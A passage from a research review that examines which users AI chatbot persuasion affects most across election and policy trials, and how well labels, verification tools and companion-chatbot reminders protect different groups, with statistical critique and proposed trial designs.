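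| Experiment | Participants | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at 100 | Average effect (95% interval) | Change in effect per standard deviation of starting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | Harris | Trump | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.5) |
| Canada | 1,530 | Carney | Poilievre | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland | 2,118 | Trzaskowski | Nawrocki | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) |

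The effects for Canada and Poland are for chatbots with the standard instructions. Other arms changed those instructions. For example, telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence reduced the effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

The average effect here is the difference between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it combines the persuasive effects of both chatbots. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in the other two countries.

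In the American experiment, the gap was 3.7 points among people who started one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, and 2.1 points among people who started equally far towards Harris. This interaction was significant (p = 0.038) and remained so when the researchers removed 65 people who had failed an attention check. The Canadian and Polish interactions were not significant, but their intervals include both zero and the American estimate, so the three results are compatible. The two null results also don't establish that everyone responded alike. The Canadian interval is consistent with a gap up to 7 points larger at one standard deviation above the average starting preference than at one below.

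These interactions can show whether one camp responds more than the other to the two chatbots combined, but not whether a candidate's opponents are easier to persuade than supporters. Suppose that every chatbot moves opponents by 4 points and supporters by 1. A Trump supporter then moves 1 point towards Trump with the pro-Trump chatbot and 4 points away with the pro-Harris chatbot, a gap of 5. A Harris supporter moves 4 points towards Trump with the first and 1 point away with the second, so the gap is again 5. The interaction is zero even though opponents move four times as far. A third arm with a neutral conversation would have made it possible to test the two differences separately.

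The researchers did include a control group in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics. Among 99 strong opponents, a chatbot that argued for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, a chatbot that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points (interval 2.3 to 8.9). Among 193 people with less extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher after talking to the chatbot that argued for legalisation than after talking to the one that argued against it. If both were equally persuasive, each moved support by about 11 points.

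Strong opponents moved 9.3 points further than strong supporters, with a standard error of 4.7, which is borderline significant even before any correction. The difference is also hard to interpret because the two groups heard opposite arguments. Opponents may have moved further because they were more open to persuasion, or because the case for legalisation was stronger or less familiar.

The Polish trial doesn't establish that a pro-Nawrocki chatbot caused a backlash among his supporters. They moved 3.3 points away from him after talking to the chatbot, which avoided facts, and Lin and colleagues write that the chatbot caused this. But the figure is a before-to-after change among people who began on Nawrocki's side of the scale, and such people tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. In the randomised comparison, the registered model implies that people who started one standard deviation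 towards Nawrocki ended up about 2 points more favourable to him after talking to this chatbot than after talking to the opposing one, which also avoided facts. This comparison gives no support for a backlash, though it doesn't rule one out, since the opposing chatbot could have moved them even further away from him.

A moderator can also depend on the model behind the chatbot. Among the 523 Polish participants whose chatbot had the standard instructions, the gap grew by 6.2 points per standard deviation of starting preference when the chatbot used a GPT model, but shrank by 1.3 points when it used a DeepSeek model. The difference between the models is significant (interval 0.6 to 14.3). In Canada, the difference was smaller, at 3.6 points, and its interval includes zero. If this pattern is real, a finding about which voters are most persuadable may not hold for a different model.

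In their American follow-up survey, Lin and colleagues also found that persuasion persisted slightly more among people who paid close attention to election news, but only for one of five outcomes. Whether people remembered the conversation made no significant difference. The researchers asked about both after the treatment, so neither characteristic is a proper moderator.

### Trust in Canada, age in Poland

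A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier manuscript of the study, asked for breakdowns by age, education and race to clarify who was more susceptible. The published supplement has exploratory causal forests for Canada and Poland that use age, education and many other characteristics, though only the Canadian one includes ethnicity. In the Canadian forest, trust in AI ranked as the most important of 19 characteristics, and effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In the Polish forest, age ranked first of 18, and effects were smaller among older people.

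Lin and colleagues plotted each forest's estimated effects for a holdout sample, varying one characteristic at a time and keeping the others at their medians.

Using a holdout in this way doesn't necessarily test the forest. An analyst can enter the characteristics of people in the holdout into a trained forest and plot its predictions without using those people's final ratings. The plot would then look the same even if trust made no difference to how they responded. To test the prediction, the analyst has to compare the two chatbots' effects among trusting and distrustful people in the holdout. The supplement reports no such comparison, no calibration slope and no effects in sorted groups. The plots therefore show only what the forests predicted, and the error bars don't validate those predictions.

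A proper check would have had little power anyway. The Canadian forest used only the 766 participants in the arm with standard instructions, where the average effect has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the analyst held out half of them and split that half at the median level of trust, the difference in effect between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. The check could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, which is as large as the average effect. It would probably detect the difference if distrustful people moved by 5 points and trusting people by 15, but not if they moved by 8 and 12.

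The two forests also don't establish that trust matters in Canada and age in Poland. Their rankings could be due to chance, and the Polish forest also included people whose chatbot had different instructions. Age and trust in AI may be related, so both forests could have detected the same pattern, one through trust and the other through age. Showing that the countries differ would require estimating the trust interaction in each one and testing the difference, then doing the same for age. Until someone does that, it makes sense to register trust and age as two hypotheses for the next trial.

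The supplement also reports effects by policy issue, and they vary. However, participants discussed the issue they had named as most important to them. People who care most about immigration differ from people who care most about health, and they also heard different arguments, so this comparison cannot show whether the effects vary because of the people or the topics.

### Why a small gain from tailoring doesn't mean equal susceptibility

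In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how personal information about the user affects a chatbot's persuasiveness. Across three experiments covering 707 issues, they tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. The second trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, such as age and political party. The third used the same information to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one.

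On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the personalisation methods added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their findings support theories that assume little heterogeneity, citing Coppock's book. They use heterogeneity to mean that different people respond differently to different messages, which is narrower than the question of whether some people are easier to persuade than others.

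The difference is clearer if we split the effect of message *m* on person *i* into four parts:

τ_im = μ + s_i + a_m + g_im

Here μ is the overall average, s_i is how susceptible the person is to any message, a_m is how persuasive the message is for everyone, and g_im is how well this message suits this person. Tailoring can exploit only g_im, not s_i, because a person who is easy to persuade moves further whichever message they get.

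In the two invented cases below, the average effect is 8.5 points:

| Case | Person | Effect of message A | Effect of message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different susceptibility | Trusting | 16 | 16 |
| | Wary | 1 | 1 |
| Different preferences for messages | First | 12 | 5 |
| | Second | 5 | 12 |

In the first case, tailoring the message to each person gains nothing, although one person moves 16 times as far as the other. In the second, tailoring raises the average effect from 8.5 to 12 points, although both people are equally susceptible overall. People can therefore differ very widely in susceptibility even when tailoring gains little.

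This result is not even conclusive evidence that g_im is small. The chatbots without personal information could still adapt to what users told them during conversations that averaged seven turns, so the 0.43 points measure only what the extra information added beyond any such adaptation. A model might also have the right information but use it poorly, or need information that the researchers did not collect.

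In the same experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training raised the average effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points overall, and from 15.2 to 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Both before and after this increase, the effect among people who disagreed was about 1.6 times the overall effect.

This pattern could arise even if opponents are no easier to persuade. Suppose that a chatbot moves everyone 19 per cent of the way from their first rating to 100, the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 20 then moves by 15.2 points and someone who starts at 70 by 5.7. The first person moves much further in scale points, but both move by the same share of the remaining distance, which is roughly what we would expect from Coppock's account. Evaluators who care about shifts in public opinion still need to know that the first person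 moves further, but the difference isn't a sign of a vulnerable personality.

### Fourteen characteristics in the expert-persuader study

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues has the most systematic list of user characteristics. They specified 14 demographic, political and psychological variables in advance and corrected the interaction tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people with less initial support for the position and among people with less knowledge of the issue. These were the only two interactions that remained significant after correction, both with q-values below 0.001.

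The result for knowledge fits the researchers' explanation of why AI is more persuasive. AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive. People who know little about an issue have more to learn from these claims. The result also fits research on human campaigns, cited in the 2025 paper, in which information about less familiar candidates persuaded voters more.

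The other 12 variables give some support to the expectation of similar effects. The study found a 1.6-point difference between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of knowledge. The p-value was below 0.001, so this difference was more than 3.3 times its standard error, which puts the standard error below 0.5 points. With similar precision, the study would probably have detected a difference of about 1.4 points for other traits that vary as evenly across the sample. It would have been much less sensitive to a trait that only a few per cent of participants had.

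However, all of these tests measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not its total effect. If AI moves one person by 20 points and human persuaders move the same person by 15, the advantage is 5 points. It is also 5 points for someone whom AI moves by 6 and humans by 1. The first person is much more susceptible to AI, but this analysis would show no difference between the two. To find who is most affected by AI, researchers would have to test the same 14 interactions while comparing the AI arms with the neutral conversation, which the study's design allows.

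The researchers also estimated AI's advantage in 49 subgroups, such as individual age bands. It ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points and was statistically significant in 45 of them. This is good evidence that AI beats human persuaders among most kinds of participant. It is weaker evidence about which kinds differ, because estimates from 49 groups of different sizes would vary even if the true advantage were the same in all of them. The advantage varied about as widely across the ten policy issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

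Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Like the interaction tests, these figures compare two kinds of persuader, so we can't tell from them how many opponents would have switched after a neutral chat.

### Personality, trust in language models and views on modified food

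Smaller studies have identified psychological traits that seem to make people susceptible. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views.

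The researchers started with 58 features of the users and conversations and used an algorithm to find the set that best predicted these ratings. People reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed effortful thinking more. Trust had the strongest positive association.

These results don't establish that the conversations affected such people more, because the study had no group without AI conversations and participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. Agreeable people may be more inclined to tell researchers that a conversation influenced them, and people who trust language models may credit the model for opinions they already held. Participants' convictions remained fairly stable over the four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the large changes that some of them reported.

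Participants answered the trust questionnaire before every conversation, so from the second week onwards their answers could reflect earlier conversations. A persuasive first conversation might raise both trust and later reports of change.

The accuracy of the predictions is also uncertain. The selected features explained 34 per cent of the variation in reported change in a random forest, while the fixed effects in a more conventional model explained 17 per cent. Part of the gap may come from patterns that only the forest could capture. It may also arise because each person appears four times in the data. Unless cross-validation keeps all four of a person's conversations in the same fold, a forest can identify people by details such as age and household size, and predict their answers from those they gave in other conversations.

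The researchers found the traits through a search, and the methods section mentions no preregistration. The data don't support the word "only" in the title. To show that other people can't be persuaded, the researchers would need an estimated effect close to zero among them.

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, asked 813 people in China to discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot. They randomised whether the chatbot knew the participant's demographic details, their views on the risks of such food, both or neither. Average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so both this rise and the differences between kinds of people are before-to-after changes, not comparisons with people who had no conversation.

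The researchers had predicted that people with more AI literacy and more trust in science would respond more to personalised persuasion. Instead, attitudes rose less among people with more experience of AI and among those with more trust in science. But the researchers pooled all four arms in these tests, including the one without personalisation, so the results don't directly test the prediction. That would require checking whether each trait changed the difference in effect between personalised and generic conversations.

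Much of the association between trust in science and attitude change may reflect people's prior views. People who trusted science more already had more favourable attitudes, which left less room for those attitudes to rise. In the full sample, the rise was 0.21 points smaller for each extra point of trust. Among the 556 people with unfavourable views of the food's risks, it was only 0.03 points smaller (p = 0.54). The abstract nevertheless reports the trust result for this sceptical group, although the study's table shows no significant association there.

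Xi and colleagues also conclude that full personalisation helped mainly among people with favourable prior views, but their results give no real evidence that the two groups responded differently. Personalisation added a significant 0.26 points among people with favourable views and a non-significant 0.16 among sceptics. The difference between these estimates is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.15.

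The result for knowledge of AI holds up better on this check. More knowledge went with a larger rise among sceptics and a smaller one among everyone else, and the two slopes differ (p ≈ 0.02). However, the researchers tested four characteristics in each of three models without correcting for multiple testing, and they mention no preregistration in their methods section. One of the four characteristics was how much people had enjoyed the conversation, which they could only report afterwards.

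### Comparing the moderators

Other large studies focus on differences between chatbots and topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. In the first, four chatbots raised agreement with the side they argued for by an average of 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. On immigration, the effect ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the second, the chatbots always argued against the participant's initial view, so the results can't show whether opponents move further than supporters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also tested features of the studies it reviewed, such as the model and the topic, but not characteristics of the users.

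A person's starting view is the only characteristic that several trials link to how much AI changes their attitudes. In Vargiu and Nai's election trial, attitudes changed more among a candidate's opponents, which agrees with the personalisation and expert-persuader studies. The pattern depends on the outcome measured, because in some trials actions and the intention to vote changed more among supporters.

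For broad groups such as age bands, the evidence so far fits Coppock's expectation fairly well, although most of it concerns AI's advantage over humans. Valkenburg and Peter's expectation has not yet been tested fairly. The studies that measured personality had no control group, and the trials with randomised comparisons were too small, or recruited too broadly, to find a rare group with a much larger effect. Trust in AI is the most promising candidate for a registered test because it emerged from two very different studies, though neither confirmed it.

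| Moderator | Studies | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view of the issue | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025; Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Larger effect, or larger advantage over humans, among people who disagree | Fairly strong for attitudes; room on the scale may explain much of it |
| Preferred candidate | Lin and colleagues, three elections | Larger combined effect among people leaning towards Trump; same direction but not significant in Canada and Poland | Modest; registered test, but a small difference |
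| Knowledge of the issue | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI's advantage over humans is larger among people who know less | Moderate; specified in advance and corrected, but one study and no comparison with a neutral chat |
| Trust in AI | Lin and colleagues, Canada; Carrillo and colleagues | Larger effect, or more self-reported change, with more trust | Weak; one unvalidated forest and one study without a control group |
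| Age | Lin and colleagues, Poland | Smaller effect among older people | Weak; one unvalidated forest with 18 characteristics |
| Agreeableness, extraversion and enjoyment of thinking | Carrillo and colleagues | More self-reported change | Very weak; no causal effect measured, and selected from 58 features |
| Experience of AI | Xi and colleagues | Less change with more experience | Weak; before-to-after change only |
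| Knowledge of AI | Xi and colleagues | More change with more knowledge, only among sceptics | Very weak; before-to-after change and no correction for multiple tests |
| Trust in science | Xi and colleagues | Less change with more trust | Very weak; almost absent among sceptics |
| Country | Akbulut and colleagues | Outcomes differ between India, the UK and the US | None for a difference in effect |

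## What trials show about who is helped or harmed by warnings and other safeguards

The user traits that affect how well a safeguard works may differ from those that affect how well AI persuades, because a warning only works on users who notice it, believe it and act on it. Who benefits may therefore depend on the kind of safeguard. The most detailed figures for separate groups of users come from a study of labels identifying AI as the author of a text.

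### Labels that name an AI as the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 American adults a message of about 100 words on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

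Participants moved 9.74 points towards the message on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone read a message, so this figure is the change from before reading to after. Final support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than without a label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the study rules out an average reduction of more than about 2 points.

Gallegos and colleagues also tested whether party, education, age, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI changed the label's effect, and they describe the null result as robust across these characteristics. But the intervals in the appendix to their 2025 preprint don't rule out sizable differences. The interval for the interaction with being a Republican runs from −0.5 to 15.7 points, and the one for education runs from −16.2 to 0.4.

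Those two intervals overstate the uncertainty about ordinary comparisons. The first compares Republicans with the roughly 6 per cent of participants who were not Democrats, Republicans or independents, and the second appears to compare opposite ends of the education scale. The published estimates for larger groups allow more useful comparisons. Each figure in the table below is the effect of the AI label on that group compared with no label, so a negative number means the label reduced persuasion.

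| Comparison | First group | Second group | Difference (95% interval) | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 4.7 | −1.2 | 5.9 (0.6 to 11.1) | 7.5 |
| Above and below the median age | −1.4 | 1.7 | −3.1 (−6.7 to 0.6) | 5.3 |
| Bachelor's degree and less education | −0.7 | 1.0 | −1.7 (−5.4 to 2.0) | 5.3 |
| High and low experience with AI | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 (−3.0 to 4.3) | 5.2 |
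| High and low knowledge of the policy | −2.3 | 0.5 | −2.8 (−11.6 to 5.9) | 12.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the standard errors for each group, assuming the usual 80 per cent power. If the label had removed half of the shift among older participants and none of it among younger ones, the study would have had about a three in four chance of detecting that difference. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the sample, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points, which is larger than the whole 9.74-point shift.

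The largest difference is between the parties. Among Republicans, the label seems to have made the messages more persuasive, by 4.7 points (interval 0.2 to 9.3). This is plausible because the label described "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which some readers may take as a recommendation. But the result is one of many possible comparisons, and correcting only for the three party groups raises its p-value from 0.043 to 0.129. The effect is worth testing in a registered study but is not yet established.

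Gallegos and colleagues report one difference by age. Older participants moved 3.1 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert (interval 0.5 to 5.8 points less). The adjusted p-value was 0.044, but the adjustment covered only the two age groups. A Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment across all 12 of the study's subgroup tests of this comparison would give about 0.23. A regulator would also care more about the comparison with unlabelled text, which the researchers call the most appropriate baseline. In that comparison, the AI label's effect on older participants was −1.4 points (interval −4.0 to 1.3).

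### Labels that change other judgements

Like the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, a label may change how people perceive a text without reducing the text's influence. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A random half also saw a note that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it.

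The researchers randomised features of the material along with the label, to test whether they changed the label's effect. The effect did not differ significantly between articles that gave one side and articles that gave both. The label lowered perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to read the explanation, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between, say, young and old readers. It suggests that labels may lose some of their force as the public becomes familiar with AI, although reading one paragraph is a poor proxy for years of use.

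The same data could provide a direct test. Before showing the article, the researchers asked the 1,913 people who had read the explanation how much they had heard about generative AI. An analyst could check whether the label's effect within that half depends on their answers.

Labels may work differently on pictures than on arguments, because a viewer who sees the label learns that the pictured event may never have happened, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A null result for written arguments is therefore weak evidence about who would benefit from labels on fake photographs.

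The clearest claim that different users need different labels comes from a very small study, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), *See, trust, and interact*. In it, 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, viewed social media posts with no label, a simple AI label or a more detailed one. The analysis used 54 valid questionnaires. The simple label raised trust in AI more among light internet users than among heavy ones, and the advantage of the detailed label over the simple one grew with internet use.

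With about 18 students in each arm, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between light and heavy users only if it was close to two standard deviations. They list eight significant interactions, but several of the outcomes are parts of the same trust or literacy scale, so these are not eight separate pieces of evidence. They also treat higher trust as a benefit. A student who trusts a social media bot more after reading a label may be easier to mislead, so the study doesn't show whom either label protects.

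### Offering a tool and using it

Verification tools ask more of people than labels do, because users have to decide to check. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested such tools in a preregistered experiment with 477 people. Participants put a question to an AI health assistant that gave false answers in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. There were four versions of the safeguard:

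- no verification option;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a verification button that participants had to click before they could continue;
- a verification button that they could click if they wanted to.

Participants put more trust in the more conversational assistant. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's announcement of the study, reports that the warning icon was not enough on its own and that trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of the participants who had a choice used the button.

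This pattern may have arisen because checking made people more sceptical, or because sceptical people were more likely to check. Where clicking was voluntary, comparing users with non-users can't separate these explanations, because people chose whether to click. In the arm with the compulsory button, everyone had to click, so comparing it with the arm without a button measures the effect of checking.

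The invented example below shows how misleading that choice can be. Half of the participants are cautious and always check when they can, while the other half are trusting and never check. The figures are ratings of a false answer's credibility, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of user | No tool | Tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, checks | 40 | 30 |
| Trusting, does not check | 70 | 70 |
| Everyone | 55 | 50 |

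Checking lowers a cautious user's rating by 10 points. But comparing users with non-users in the arm with the tool gives a gap of 40 points, because the two groups already differed by 30. Comparing users with everyone in the arm without the tool also overstates the effect, at 25 points.

The sound comparison is between the two arms as randomised. Offering the tool lowers the average rating from 55 to 50, so the effect of the offer is 5 points. If the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it, all of that effect comes from the people who checked:

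effect among users = effect of the offer / share who use the tool = 5 / 0.5 = 10

It may be wrong to assume that the tool has no effect on people who ignore it, because a visible "verify" button might reassure them that the answers are reliable and lead them to trust the answers more without checking any.

A company deciding whether to add an optional checking button needs to know the effect of offering it to everyone, including people who will never click it. Someone who wants to know whether checking works needs the effect among people who use the button. Neither figure shows what would happen if the non-users checked too, and they may need the tool most.

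The arm with the compulsory button can help with that. Suppose it lowers the average rating in the example to 47, 3 points below the arm with the optional button. If cautious users respond the same way whether or not they have a choice, the 3-point difference must come from the trusting half, whose ratings fell by an average of 3/0.5 = 6 points. The experiment by Liao and Sundar is one of the few safeguard trials that allow this calculation, but it is too small to make the result precise. With about 119 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect on non-users would have to be about 18 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

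### Who checks

In another experiment, checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the answers could have influenced it, but everyone saw the same mix of right and wrong ones.

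An optional tool probably reaches people who are already sceptical and misses many who accept whatever the chatbot tells them. Researchers should report how many people in each group used the tool, as well as the effect of offering it. If lonely or very trusting users gain nothing from the offer, the tool may not work for them or they may never open it, and those problems need different solutions.

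Checking also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In this experiment, consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites did not. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources mislead people, so searching may help more with easier questions.

More scepticism does not always help users. Participants who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, but better when it was right. A safeguard that lowers everyone's trust could therefore protect people from false answers but also lead them to reject true ones. Liao and Sundar's assistant gave only false information, so their study could not measure that second effect. A trial that includes both true and false answers can show whether a tool makes a group of users better at telling them apart or just more suspicious.

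Researchers also need to be careful when excluding people who missed or disbelieved a label. In one registered analysis, Gallegos and colleagues removed 29 people from the AI-label arm and 57 from the human-label arm because they did not believe the stated author, but nobody from the arm without a label. This could leave fewer sceptics in some arms than others.

### The dispute over reminders

Some governments now require companion chatbots, which offer conversation and emotional support, to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human. A New York law requires a reminder at least every three hours, including a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors. The reasoning is that people who remember they are talking to a chatbot will be less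 likely to become dependent on it.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, disputed this in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They point out that people who become attached to a chatbot usually know it isn't human. Many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens the attachment. Reminding them that it isn't human might therefore increase their dependence.

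They worry more that reminders may cause distress. Some users feel supported by a chatbot but also sad that it is artificial. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius argues that a reminder could make isolated people feel "even more alone". The researchers warn that in extreme cases a reminder might encourage suicidal thoughts, because some users may want to join the chatbot in its own reality. They expect less harm in less emotional conversations, and want research on when reminders should appear or pause.

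Users' own accounts suggest that reminders that a chatbot isn't a person could hurt some people and help others. One person quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) wanted to chat when feeling low, then remembered that the bot was fictitious and felt lonelier. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI for lack of anyone else. But a reminder might have helped another user in *The Rise of AI Companions*, who described an attachment that became almost delusional, in which the characters seemed more real and sentient than intended.

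There is a reasonable case for the rules beyond such examples. Reminders are easy to add, most users can ignore them, and an interruption after three hours may prompt someone to stop for the night regardless of its wording. Children may also be less sure than adults about what a chatbot can feel.

The evidence that attached users already know they are talking to a machine is weaker than it looks. Studies of people attached to chatbots leave out those who didn't become attached because they remembered that the chatbot was a machine. Users can also know this without having it in mind during a late-night conversation. And a user's sadness about talking to a machine doesn't prove that a reminder would make them sadder.

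No published randomised trial seems to measure the effect of reminders that a chatbot is not human separately for lonely users. The closest trials did not randomise reminders. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomised companion chatbot use for 21 days and found no significant average effect on social health. People who wanted more social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, but lonelier people did not. If reminders work by reducing this tendency, a trial should measure the desire for connection as well as loneliness.

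### A trial of reminders

A useful trial would recruit people who already use a companion chatbot. Before it starts, participants would report how lonely they are, how often they feel low and how sure they are that the chatbot has no feelings. The researchers would recruit enough lonely people to make up half of the sample, then randomly assign everyone within each half to one of three arms:

- no reminder, where the law allows it;
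- the standard reminder every three hours;
- a gentler reminder that waits until an emotional conversation has ended.

In New York, where companion platforms must show reminders, the trial could still compare wordings, or compare the legal minimum with more frequent reminders.

A trial of a three-hour reminder can randomise people when they first reach three hours in a session. The software shows the reminder to one group and only records the time for the other, so both groups contain the same kinds of heavy user. Since only people with long sessions see the reminder, including everyone would dilute its effect. Comparing people who saw a reminder with people who didn't would repeat the mistake of comparing users with non-users, who may already differ in other ways. Later sessions can't be used to select people for the comparison, because the first reminder may change how long they stay.

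Researchers should keep the outcomes separate because they test different claims. Measuring distress shortly after the reminder would test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's main concern, while measuring dependence, hours of use and time spent with other people after four weeks would test the case for the law. Both sides could be right if reminders upset lonely users at first and loosen their attachment later. The researchers should also register two predictions about moderators, that lonely people will feel more distress and that people who are unsure whether the chatbot has feelings will benefit more.

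According to the earlier power calculation, 2,000 people in the no-reminder and standard-reminder arms would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in the standard reminder's effect between lonely people and everyone else. A trial of that size is realistic, since *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment on chatbots and loneliness with more than 12,000 French adults.

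Rare harm is much harder to measure. If reminders raised the share of lonely users with serious suicidal thoughts from 1 to 1.5 per cent, a trial would need about 7,700 lonely people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. A smaller trial that found no change in average distress would not rule out such an increase. The researchers would also need clinical support from the first day.

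### Changes to the chatbot itself

Some safeguards change how a chatbot behaves instead of telling users about it. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on the California law, gives the example of a distressed teenager who turns to a companion chatbot late at night. It argues that the teenager's safety depends on what the chatbot does, not on disclosures or reminders.

Making a chatbot less friendly is one possible safeguard. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave people a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and praised their questions. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.03), though accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly. The statistical models include warmth and trust as separate predictors but no interaction between them, so we can't tell from them whether a neutral tone protects trusting users more than others.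 Warmth is also only part of flattery, since a chatbot can be friendly and still disagree with the user.

None of the trials described above tested crisis messages, enforced breaks or protections designed for teenagers. Crisis messages and breaks raise the same problem as reminders, because a user's behaviour triggers them. Researchers can again randomise users at the first trigger and record when those in the control arm would have seen a message or break. A trial of protections for teenagers would also have to recruit teenagers, whom adult survey panels exclude.

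Authorship labels are the only safeguard with some evidence that effects don't differ greatly between groups, and that evidence covers education and experience with AI. For verification tools, the evidence of differences is about who uses them. Most other safeguards have no useful evidence either way.

| Safeguard | Evidence about differences between users | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI authorship label on a written argument | Differences by education or experience with AI are probably below about 5 points; party and age remain open | Moderate for education and experience, weak for party and age |
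| Simple or detailed label on social media posts | Light and heavy internet users seemed to respond differently | Very weak; 54 students, and trust instead of protection |
| Disclosure of a chatbot's persuasive aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant difference by prior support | Too weak to rule out a moderate difference |
| Optional verification tool | Some people always check and others never do, so the offer cannot help everyone equally | Fairly strong for use, weak for the effect of checking |
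| Recurring reminder that a chatbot is not human | Arguments and personal accounts on both sides | No trial evidence by loneliness |
| Less warmth or flattery | An average effect of warmth on agreement with wrong answers | No evidence by group |
| Crisis messages, breaks and protections for teenagers | Not tested in these trials | None from these trials |

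## Judging whether an average result hides harm to a small group

Suppose a warning prevents 2 points of persuasion in 97 per cent of users but backfires on the other 3 per cent, who move 20 points further towards the chatbot's position. The average protection is

0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 20 = 1.34

In a trial of 2,000 people with a standard deviation of 12 points, a typical interval would run from 0.3 to 2.4, and the researchers would report a small but significant benefit. They could not tell from that result that 60 of the participants belonged to a group the warning harms. If the warning had helped that group as much as everyone else, the average would have been 2.0, which is inside the same interval.

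If a share q of users lose h points and everyone else gains b, the average stays positive as long as

h < b(1 − q)/q

If the warning helps 97 per cent of users by an average of 2 points, it could harm the other 3 per cent by an average of almost 65 points and still look helpful overall.

If the researchers had recorded who belonged to the group, they would have found the harm easily, because the 22-point gap is seven times its standard error. Such harm stays hidden when nobody measured the relevant characteristic, when the group is even smaller, or when the harm is an event that a rating scale doesn't record.

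### When nobody in the group has a serious event

In a trial of 2,000, a group that makes up 2 per cent of participants has 40 members, of whom about 20 receive the treatment. Suppose none of the 20 has a serious event, such as a mental health crisis. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events among n people is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution, which for 20 people is

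1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

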